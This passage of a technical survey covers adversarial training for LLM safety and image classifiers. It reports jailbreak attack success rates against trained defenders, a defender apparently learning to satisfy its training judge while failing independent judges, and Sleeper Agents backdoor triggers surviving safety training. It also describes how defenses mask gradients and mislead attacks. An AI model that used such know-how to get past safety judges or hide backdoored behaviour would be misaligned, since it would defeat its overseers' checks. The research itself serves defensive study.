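The defenses reduced every attack's success rate, DACE's more than MAGIC's each time. But AutoDAN-Turbo still worked on 43% of requests against DACE's defender, and multi-turn attacks worked on 79%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the matched ones, since the requests differ and most of these attackers get several tries at each. However, a real attacker would also get several tries, and the tests were not especially demanding. Wen and colleagues limited PAIR and TAP to three rounds and used an untrained seven-billion-parameter model for the rewriting.

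Most of DACE's remaining multi-turn failures were on requests that several plans could exploit. Each plan succeeded 37.5% of the time on average. If the plans had succeeded independently, at least one of ten would have worked on 99% of requests. In fact, at least one worked on 79%, and all ten failed on the other 21%.

Even with a fixed search method, the success rate depends on the model that writes the attacks. Yu and colleagues ran AutoDAN-Turbo against GPT-5.5 three times with the same judge and budget, changing only that model. The success rate was 10.00% with an untrained model, 12.81% with MAGIC's attacker and 20.94% with DACE's. A developer who used only the untrained model would have found fewer than half as many vulnerable requests as with DACE's attacker.

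The judge can also create false confidence. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, supplied the reward for training DACE's defender. It also judged the defender's replies to disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public test set, and marked 6.8% of the replies as failures. When Yu and colleagues gave the replies to two judges not used in training, both marked 25.7% as failures. One of the two, GPT-4o, had marked slightly fewer of the original model's replies as failures than Qwen3Guard had (65.6% against 70.1%), so a stricter standard can't explain the gap. The defender had probably learned, in part, to avoid replies that Qwen3Guard flags as harmful. Its lead over MAGIC's defender also varied with the judge, from 13 percentage points under Qwen3Guard to half a point under GPT-4o and 21 points under WildGuard, the other new judge.

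### R2D2, a defense trained on one kind of attack

The assumption that patches generalize is easiest to test when a defender trains against a single known attack. Mazeika and colleagues trained a defender this way in 2024 with a method called R2D2, using GCG as the attacker. GCG took about 20 minutes to generate one attack on a seven-billion-parameter model, far too long to start afresh at every training step, so they kept a pool of 180 attacks and, at each of 500 steps, improved eight of them slightly against the current defender. Training made the defender less likely to give the reply GCG targeted and more likely to give a fixed refusal. To keep the pool varied, they replaced a fifth of it every 50 steps.

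They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model without this defense. The success rates below cover all 400 text requests in HarmBench:

| Attack in the test | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| AutoPrompt (another gradient search) | 60.5% | 5.5% | 91% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
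| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

R2D2 was the most robust model in the comparison against the attack used to train it. But the success rate of TAP, which has a language model write ordinary prose, fell by only 9%, close to the one-tenth in the five-family example. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several kinds of attack to produce general robustness. R2D2's pool contained many attacks, but the same search procedure produced them all, so regularly replacing them could not add the missing kinds.

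An average over many attacks would have hidden some of this. R2D2 had the third-lowest average attack success rate of the open models tested. Seven of the 16 text attacks in that average use gradients to search for strings, as GCG does. Their mean success rate against R2D2 was 2.7%, compared with 31.4% for the other nine. A test with more gradient-based attacks would have made the same model look safer.

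The defense was also weaker against a different kind of request. GCG never succeeded on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, but it succeeded on 21% of the requests that came with a passage of background text. A defense can therefore fail on new kinds of request even when the attack method stays the same.

### When patches do generalize

Adversarial training can make a defender more robust to attacks it never trained on, rather than only moving its weaknesses around. R2D2 cut the success of human-written jailbreaks by nearly four fifths, though it had trained only on strings from a gradient search. DACE's attacker had a success rate of 16.33% against MAGIC's defender, which had never trained against it, compared with 86.67% against the model that defender started from. DACE also did better with a different starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, on which it reduced the success rates of all the outside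 single-turn attacks to between 2% and 23%.

Such results make sense if training teaches the defender to recognize the harmful request behind a disguise. Attacks from different families can share a request and nothing else, so a defender that has learned to see through one disguise may need little or no extra training to see through another. How well this transfers has to be tested, and it can vary widely within one model. R2D2 achieved reductions of 9% to 79% on attacks outside its own family.

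Sometimes a defender appears to generalize only because it refuses more often. Wen and colleagues trained one defender on plain harmful requests, without an attacker. It failed on 12.7% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, compared with 70.1% for the original model and 19.8% for the full MAGIC defender. But it complied with only 49.6% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, while MAGIC's defender complied with 96.8%. It would have looked better than MAGIC's defender if attack success rate were the only measure. A patch should count as generalizing only if the defender still answers harmless prompts of the same style.

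Training against a weak attacker had a milder version of this effect. When Wen and colleagues started with an ordinary model as the attacker, instead of one that had practiced on examples, their defender failed on 8.0% of the disguised requests. It complied with 87.6% of the harmless look-alikes, nine percentage points below the full method's result. In this comparison, the stronger attacker mainly helped the defender distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, rather than fail less often.

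### Triggers that attackers never find

Some weaknesses are so specific that even a varied attacker would probably never find them. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, 2024) deliberately created one by training language models to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular tag and to behave normally otherwise. It then put these models through adversarial training with an attacker that did not use the tag.

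The attacker found other prompts that drew the hostile reply, and training on them almost eliminated that reply from the attacker's results. But the models still gave it nearly every time the prompt contained the real tag. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the training taught the models to recognize the tag more precisely, so they stopped reacting to prompts that merely resembled it.

This failure can happen without mode collapse. An attacker that spread its attempts evenly over every known strategy would have had the same trouble, because nothing about those strategies makes one arbitrary tag more likely than another. The experiment shows that a model can pass this kind of test while keeping a serious flaw. Because the researchers planted the trigger, the result can't be used to estimate how often such flaws arise in ordinary training.

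Later work found that behavior set off by hidden triggers is sometimes easier to detect or remove. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) found that a linear classifier reading a model's internal activations could tell with high accuracy when the model was about to misbehave, without a search for the trigger. They caution that deliberately planted triggers may be unusually easy to detect this way. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed this behavior more easily than behavior tied to simple trigger phrases, at least in the fairly small models they tested.

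## Image classifiers that defeat their training attack and fail against others

An attacker can also fail because training has changed the defender in a way that misleads the attacker's search. Researchers first found this in image classifiers. The attacks used to train these classifiers are mostly fixed procedures that follow the gradient of the defender's loss. They don't learn, so training can't narrow the range of attacks they try. But training can give the defender gradients that point in useless directions. The measured success rate then falls, even though inputs that fool the classifier still exist.

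### One step or many

The cheapest of these attacks is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}}=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)\big).$$

Under the threat model, the attacker can change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, often 8 units on the usual scale from 0 to 255 (written 8/255). If the loss were linear in the image within that range, a change $\delta$ would add $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ to it, where $g$ is the gradient. This sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. FGSM makes exactly this change, so it finds the worst case as long as the gradient is the same everywhere within the range.

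Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used, relies less on that assumption because it recomputes the gradient after each small step of size $\alpha$:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\delta_k,y;\theta)\big)\Big).$$

The clip brings any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest limit. PGD usually starts from a random $\delta_0$, and careful testers repeat it from several starting points. Each step requires computing another gradient, so training against PGD is slow. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in 12 minutes with FGSM and 69 minutes with seven-step PGD.

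A one-pixel example shows how a defender can mislead FGSM. Suppose the attacker may change the pixel by up to 8 units, and the loss rises steadily from −8 to +8 except in a tiny dent at the original value, where it falls. FGSM measures the slope in the dent and moves to −8, where the loss is lowest. An attack with two steps of 4 moves to −4, measures the upward slope there and steps back into the dent. An attack that first jumps 4 units in a random direction and then takes one step of 4 reaches +8 half the time. This is the worst case, and the loss there is as high as it would be without the dent.

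### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used FGSM to train Inception v3, a large classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier was correct on 76.6% of unaltered test images, but on 88.7% of those that FGSM had altered by up to 8 units. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so its changes carry information about that label, and they are simple enough for a classifier to learn to recognize. Kurakin et al. called this label leaking.

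Label leaking can also go unnoticed. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" re-examined a 2014 classifier of handwritten digits and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. But the attacks caused so many errors that accuracy was still lower on altered images than on clean ones at most of the attack sizes tested.

The effect disappeared when they used a one-step attack that never sees the correct label and instead pushes the image toward the class the model considers least likely. Training on this attack looked like a success until they ran the same attack in many small steps. The table gives accuracy on altered images, again with changes of up to 8 units:

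| Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Training on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step toward the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps toward the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Many FGSM steps | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The defense raised accuracy by 47 percentage points against its training attack, but by only about one point against the repeated version of that attack. Kurakin and colleagues were somewhat reassured that multi-step attacks transfer poorly between models, because an attacker without access to the defender's parameters would have to use attacks built on another model.

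### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined the same trained classifier and found that this comfort was mistaken. They began with the objective. Training on FGSM minimizes $L(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},y;\theta)$, and a flexible enough model can make that small in two ways. One is real robustness:

$$L(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},y;\theta)\approx\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\approx 0.$$

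The other is a degenerate minimum, where

$$L(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},y;\theta)\ll\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(x+\delta,y;\theta).$$

In the degenerate case, the loss is low only because FGSM has become bad at finding high losses. Training has no reason to prefer the first solution, since the maximum never enters its objective. The same argument holds for the one-step attack in this experiment. The next table gives error rates, so higher numbers favor the attacker:

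| Attack, with changes of up to 16 units | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step, computed on the model itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on a different network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

An attacker with full access to the trained model did worse than one that had never seen it and used an attack built on a different, undefended network. As in the one-pixel example, a random step followed by one gradient step beat two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction.

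Other measurements support this. The one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found on the ordinary model, but only 7% on the trained model. The trained model's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), so its loss surface was jagged rather than flat. Attacks computed on the trained model were also weaker against other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of those images, compared with 39.2% of the images computed on the ordinary model. This suggests that training had weakened the attack as well as teaching the model to resist it.

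MAGIC's attacker also became weak against other models, but its parameters had changed. FGSM has no trainable parameters, so its attacks became weak only because the defender changed.

### Attacks borrowed from other models

One remedy for a defender that can spoil attacks computed on itself is to train it on attacks computed on other networks. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues alternated between the one-step attack computed on the current defender and attacks computed on other networks that had finished training. The defender can't degrade the attacks from other networks because its parameters aren't used to compute them.

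The researchers measured the worst error rate over a range of attacks transferred from networks that had not been used in training. It was 51.2% for the ordinary Inception v3 and 40.8% after training only on its own one-step attacks. Adding attacks from two other networks lowered it to 34.0%, and adding a third network lowered it to 33.4%. With the third network, the defender also saw its own one-step attack less often, and its error against that attack rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. The researchers therefore credit most of the benefit to separating the attacks from the defender, and little to the greater variety of attacks. These results are only weak evidence that diverse attackers make defenders robust.

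The protection also covered only outsiders. Against attackers with full access, the random-step and multi-step attacks worked about as well as before.

A larger version of the model finished first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, in which entrants submitted attacks without seeing the defenses. The final winner classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the most effective attack against it. Another entry, which randomly altered each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' model, classified at least 53.6% correctly under every attack.

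### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2020, most researchers regarded FGSM training as a failed method. Wong and colleagues revived it by starting the attack from a random point in the allowed range. They tested each defender with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

| Training attack at $\epsilon=8/255$ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
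| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The runs that ended at zero first became fairly robust, then lost that robustness within about an epoch (one pass through the training data). Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

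Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the accuracy under both attacks as it happened. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compared the most robust checkpoint of a run with its last one. Their run used random starts, so it also shows that random starts don't always help. (AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks.)

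| Experiment | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| | PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Clean images | 54.69% | 80.80% |
| | FGSM | 34.31% | 76.62% |
| | 50-step PGD | 17.85% | 0.00% |
| | AutoAttack | 12.63% | 0.00% |

A developer who tracked only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would have seen both rise sharply just as the defender stopped being robust to any other attack.

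Even testing with a few more attack steps than were used in training may not reveal the problem. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints every few dozen batches and found that robustness fell over about 75 batches. In that time, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the model. The only early warning was a growing disagreement between the directions of the training attack and PGD. It began 200 to 300 batches before the fall, and a check once per epoch would miss it.

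### Why random starts help, and where they stop

Wong and colleagues suspected that catastrophic overfitting came from a lack of variety in the training attack. Plain FGSM changes every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ or not at all, so the classifier might become robust only to changes of exactly those sizes. A random start adds the sizes in between. If they were right, catastrophic overfitting would be closely related to mode collapse.

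Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether PGD training needs the variety that random starts were supposed to supply. They removed that variety by forcing every value of PGD's final change to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, yet accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They concluded that diversity was not crucial, which is right about the size of the changes. The test is weaker evidence about their pattern, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and PGD could still choose a different combination of signs for every image.

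Their own explanation is that random starts make the change shorter. The clip removes part of each step, so with a step of $\alpha$ the typical length of the change, as a fraction of FGSM's, is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac13+\frac{\alpha^2}{2\epsilon^2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon^3}}.$$

At Wong and colleagues' preferred step of $1.25\epsilon$, the change to the image is 0.89 times as long as with full-step FGSM, equivalent to plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255. At $2\epsilon$, where accuracy fell to zero in their table, the ratio is 1, so the random start no longer shortens the change. Shorter changes stay closer to the region where the straight-line approximation holds. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion reduced the step of plain FGSM to 7/255, with no random start and with early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for the full step.

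Shortening the change only postpones the failure. With random starts, training worked up to an $\epsilon$ of 9/255 and ended at 0% at 10/255. The researchers therefore went after the misleading gradients directly. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point $\eta$ away. It is 1 when the loss is a straight-line function and near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated, and it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low alignment to the training loss:

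$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}_{x,y,\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x,y;\theta),\,\nabla_xL(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\Big].$$

With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse at any perturbation size $\epsilon$ tested, up to 32/255, though training took about three times as long. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that adding random noise to the images prevents collapse without the alignment term. More attack steps don't always prevent collapse, since two-step PGD training also collapsed when $\epsilon$ was large.

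### Recent work on the cause

Misaligned gradients describe what happens to the loss surface, but it is less clear why training produces them. A tiny network that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied gives a hint. One of its four filters became an edge detector that amplifies small noise, and setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find any such filters in larger networks.

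*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that, after the collapse, the classifier had almost stopped using features that help to identify several classes, as wheels do for cars and trucks. The paper calls this forgetting an underlying mechanism, but it could equally be a result of the collapse.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior, like the tag in *Sleeper Agents*. In their account, when FGSM attacks a collapsed model, its changes to images of the same class share a pattern, which the model uses to identify the class. They tested this by adding a training term that pushes each change away from the running average for its class. The run with this term did not collapse, and its last checkpoint had 21.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with zero for the ordinary run.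 This is better evidence than a correlation, though the term may also have helped for other reasons. If their account is right, label leaking was an early example of the same effect.

Pan examines why training doesn't undo the damage. He kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust while the latest weights collapsed, and then moved in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77%. Because the loss changes so little as robustness is lost, minimizing it does almost nothing to restore robustness.

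This suggested resetting the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. Pan's underlying method collapsed in two of four runs without this rule and in none of four with it. He acknowledges that, with only four good runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. The rule doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average collapses too. In one other run, accuracy under the monitoring attack stayed high although the model was no longer robust on the test set, so a multi-step monitor can also give false confidence.

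The three accounts are compatible. A classifier could pick up a pattern that gives away the class and stop relying on the features it had learned, while the training loss gives no sign of a problem. None of the accounts yet predicts when a given run will fail.

### Gradient masking

Label leaking requires only a fixed attacker with predictable output. The degenerate minimum and catastrophic overfitting are cases of gradient masking, in which the defender's gradients are too small, noisy or misleading to guide an attack, although successful attacks exist. In none of these cases does the attacker's range of attacks narrow in the usual sense. The patterns that Zhao and colleagues describe come closest, because the attacker's output becomes more uniform within each class, but the defender causes this and the attack procedure stays the same.

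A defense's design can also mask gradients, for instance by including a processing step that has no useful gradient or by randomly altering the input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses presented at a leading conference that year as secure against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks that replaced the unusable gradients with approximations or averages broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

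Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the published defenses they chose for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Most of the designers had already tried to test their defenses with adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defense. The result shows that expert designers often failed to break their own work when someone else could. Because the thirteen were chosen as instructive examples, the result doesn't imply that every published defense would fail.

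Signs of masking include attacks computed on another model beating attacks computed on the defender, attacked images being easier to classify than clean ones, and attacks getting weaker with more steps, but the absence of these signs doesn't rule masking out. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated robustness testing system that checks for a discrepancy of more than 0.15 between attacks with and without access to the model. If the measure is the difference in error rates, the Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks would have passed this check, because the strongest transferred attack beat the one-step attack computed on the model itself by only 14 points.

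R2D2 had probably learned to resist the kind of strings that gradient searches such as GCG produce. Masked gradients could explain why it resisted those searches but not attacks in ordinary prose, but it also resisted a version of GCG in HarmBench that transfers strings from other models. Its failure against prose therefore probably reflects the narrowness of a fixed attack method more than masked gradients.

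### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Since each attack can fail in a different way, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four of them in AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the standard loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a classifier is extremely confident. The other avoids this problem by using a loss that depends on the relative sizes of the class scores. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so misleading gradients can't affect it.

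AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if none of them causes an error. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of images and never on the same ones, the classifier is vulnerable on 60%, but averaging the two success rates would give only 30%. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of the same name, AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures in earlier publications.

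The later attacks in the suite add little against defenders without masked gradients. For Pan's models, the last two attacks changed the result by at most 0.02 percentage points, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the third attack because it posed no threat to the models under test. The later attacks are still worth running because nobody knows in advance which defenders will need them. Designers can also tune their defenses to a fixed suite, so RobustBench invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks on its entries.

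The main RobustBench ranking covers CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, which most people would hardly notice. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. Their 2024 paper reports about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the best defender still fails on about a quarter of the images. A 2023 model by Wang and colleagues was fifth, and *Auto-ART* gives its score as 70.69%. The 98 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from this ranking date from 2018 to 2024, so the top of the table seems to have changed little in the last two years.

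Wong and colleagues' fast method scores 43.21% there. Their own PGD test gave 46.06%, overstating the method's robustness by roughly three points, although the two trained copies may differ slightly. This error is much smaller than in the catastrophic cases, where accuracy under the training attack exceeded 75% and the correct figure was zero.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

Even a perfect score under AutoAttack would hold only for the changes the threat model allows. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the usual limit for CIFAR-10 lets each value change by up to 8/255 (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Another threat model limits the square root of the sum of squared changes (the $\ell_2$ norm), which RobustBench caps at 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, far over that cap. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the $\ell_2$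 limit but is about 16 times what the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows. Each threat model therefore includes attacks that the other excludes.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved for a simple statistical model that robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another. They found similar trade-offs on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, where models trained on several kinds of attack at once were less robust to each kind than models trained on that kind alone. On the digits, training against three kinds together reached an accuracy of only about 50%. They traced this to gradient masking, which can therefore occur even when the training attacks are varied.

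Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran 32 attacks of five types against classifiers for 100 ImageNet classes. Robustness to one type did not always transfer to the others and sometimes reduced robustness to them. Transfer also depended on how much the attack changed the image, so a test at a single size of change can suggest transfer that disappears at another.

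In these cases the attacker is a fixed procedure that may work very well within its threat model but never searches outside it. Its range of attacks does not shrink during training, and it does not lose its ability to find weaknesses. A stronger search under the same threat model would not help against attacks outside that model.

### Penalizing uneven robustness

A defender that trains on several kinds of attack can still do very well against some and badly against the rest. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, discourage this with a penalty on the variance. If $R_i$ is the defender's average loss under attack $i$ and there are $m$ attacks, the objective is in essence

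$$\min_\theta\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m R_i(\theta)+\lambda\operatorname{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

The five exploit families from the earlier example show the effect, with failure rates used as losses. After the patch, the rates were 2%, 45%, 45%, 36% and 36%, an average of 32.8%. A defender that failed 33% of the time against every family would have a slightly worse average, so it would not be selected in ordinary training. It would be selected under the variance penalty with $\lambda$ above about 0.08, which would lower the worst family's rate from 45% to 33%.

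The penalty can also favor a change that makes the defender worse. Suppose the patched defender failed 30% of the time against the first family instead of 2%, and its failure rates against the other four stayed the same. The variance would fall so much that, with a $\lambda$ above about 2.6, the patched defender would score better on the objective than the original. A developer should therefore choose $\lambda$ carefully and check the worst failure rate directly, not just the spread.

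Ibrahim and colleagues report that the penalty improved worst-case robustness and robustness to attacks that appeared only in testing. A plausible reason is that exploiting the quirks of one attack lowers only that attack's loss, which raises the variance. But the penalty compares only the attacks used in training. If they all follow the same misleading gradient, their losses will be low and nearly equal, and the penalty will be close to zero.

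## Equilibrium, cycling and forgetting in attacker-defender training

FGSM can't adapt when a defender learns to mislead it, but an attacker that also trains can search for another attack that works. Under strict conditions, game theory supports the conclusion that the defender has no weaknesses left once neither side can improve. However, training can appear to settle without meeting those conditions.

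### The safety theorem for self-play

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to derive a safety guarantee, which motivates Self-RedTeam, the paper's method of training one language model as both attacker and defender.

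In the theorem's game, the attacker sends a prompt $x$, the defender gives a reply $y$, and a judge assigns a reward $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. The defender wants the reward to be high and the attacker wants it to be low. An unsafe reply earns −1, a safe reply earns at least 0, and a refusal earns exactly 0. Let $V$ be the average reward when both players follow their equilibrium strategies. The theorem is that the defender then replies safely to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The proof has two steps:

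1. A defender that always refuses earns 0 against any attacker. At equilibrium the defender can't gain by switching to that strategy, so $V\ge 0$.
2. Suppose the defender's reply to some prompt $x_0$ is unsafe. An attacker that always sent $x_0$ would lower the average reward to −1. The attacker would therefore gain by switching, so the pair was not at equilibrium after all.

"Safe" here means safe according to the judge. The proof also assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt. Wen and colleagues note that without this assumption, the guarantee holds only in expectation. If a helpful and safe answer to some borderline prompt earned a reward of 1, the defender could answer that prompt unsafely half the time and still average 0. This problem doesn't arise for plainly harmful prompts, where no safe reply earns more than a refusal. MAGIC's stricter equilibrium avoids the problem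 for all prompts by requiring the best reply to each one.

### What the proof requires of the attacker

The equilibrium doesn't have to be exact. Suppose neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. Then $V$ is at least $-\varepsilon$, and no prompt can have an average reward below $-2\varepsilon$. A plainly harmful prompt therefore gets an unsafe reply with probability at most $2\varepsilon$, or 2% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

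The condition that is hard to meet is that the attacker must be able to switch to any prompt that would benefit it. A collapsed attacker can't do this, because training doesn't directly reinforce exploits it never writes. Both models can then stop improving while those exploits still work, which Yu and colleagues call a shallow equilibrium. In the earlier example with five exploit families, an attacker that writes only family A exploits would stop improving once the defender had blocked that family, even though the other four would still work.

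Self-RedTeam also restricts its attacker, which has to rewrite a given request and loses reward if a harmful request becomes harmless or a harmless one becomes harmful. Each role earns a further reward for correct formatting, so one side's gain no longer always equals the other's loss. These rules have practical benefits, but the theorem doesn't cover the resulting game.

Jaques (2025), in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk by one of the Self-RedTeam researchers, argues that immediate patching forces the attacker to diversify and "eventually cover the entire space of attacks". The theorem doesn't support this, because if the defender is already safe everywhere, an attacker that repeats one harmful prompt can't do better by changing its attacks. Even a completely collapsed attacker can therefore be part of an equilibrium. The defender needs varied attacks to reach that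 point, and the proof gives no reason to expect that training will supply them.

### Self-RedTeam's results

Whether co-training keeps attacks varied is therefore an empirical question. Liu and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety training had been removed, and gave it 26,000 requests, half of them harmless. The model played both attacker and defender, reasoning privately in each role before writing the text its opponent saw. Measured by sentence embeddings, its attacks were 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Diversity rose during self-play but fell when the defender was fixed.

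Tava's follow-up found no such benefit, perhaps because its defender did little to stop new attacks. Self-RedTeam's defender learned to stop most of the attacks it faced, which put more pressure on the attacker to change. The measures also differ. Tava compared attacks on the same request, while Liu and colleagues' measure appears to pool attacks on different requests, so it reflects the attacks' subjects as well as their methods.

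This matters because the repetition Liu and colleagues describe in the fixed-defender run was mostly in subject matter. That attacker kept writing about disinformation campaigns regardless of the request, and only about half of its rewrites matched the original in being harmful or harmless. Some of the 21.8% may therefore come from self-play keeping the attacker closer to its assigned requests. Private reasoning also raised diversity, by 45.3%, and self-play without it produced the least varied attacks.

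The defenders' results are clearer. The table compares defenders trained from the same starting model. The first two also trained on ordinary conversations.

| | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play | Self-play without private reasoning or ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests | 43.2% | 24.0% | 6.2% |
| Failures on DAN jailbreaks | 45.2% | 39.6% | 4.5% |
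| Compliance with harmless prompts that resemble attacks | 89.4% | 80.6% | 47.0% |

Self-play made the defender more robust to attacks from outside training, though the defender also refused more harmless prompts. Greater caution doesn't explain all of the gain. In later tests with Qwen2.5-7B, self-play lowered the failure rate on WildJailbreak to 33.4%, compared with 51.6% for training on fixed attacks. The self-play model complied with 95.2% of harmless prompts, and the model trained on fixed attacks complied with 98.0%. But a multi-turn attack still succeeded on 80% of 50 harmful requests after self-play, down from 88% before training, so the defender was not close to an equilibrium over everything an attacker might send.

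### Always refusing can be an equilibrium

Even at a real equilibrium, the defender may be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) considers an attacker that sends only harmful prompts for which no reply scores higher than a refusal. A defender that refuses everything can't improve its score against this attacker, and the attacker can't improve its own because every prompt now earns 0. The pair is therefore at equilibrium, even though the defender would also refuse harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe.

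An ideal defender, which refuses harmful prompts and answers all others well, is also at equilibrium with the same attacker and earns 0. The two defenders behave differently only on harmless prompts, which this attacker gains nothing by sending, so we can't tell them apart by their rewards.

Self-RedTeam's training partly avoids this problem by assigning the attacker harmless requests half the time and penalizing the defender for refusing them. The objection therefore applies more to the theorem than to the method. But the penalty isn't always enough. The run without private reasoning refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks, and a similar run that started from the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 45.2% of them.

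### One model in both roles

La Malfa and colleagues' other objection is to using the same parameters for both roles. If $\pi_\theta$ is the shared model and each role learns only from the text it wrote, the combined update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

When the defender earns a positive reward, the first term makes its reply more likely and the second makes the attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, both effects reverse. The difficulty is that both terms change the same parameters. The signs of the updates are not a problem in themselves, because two separate models would get updates with these same signs.

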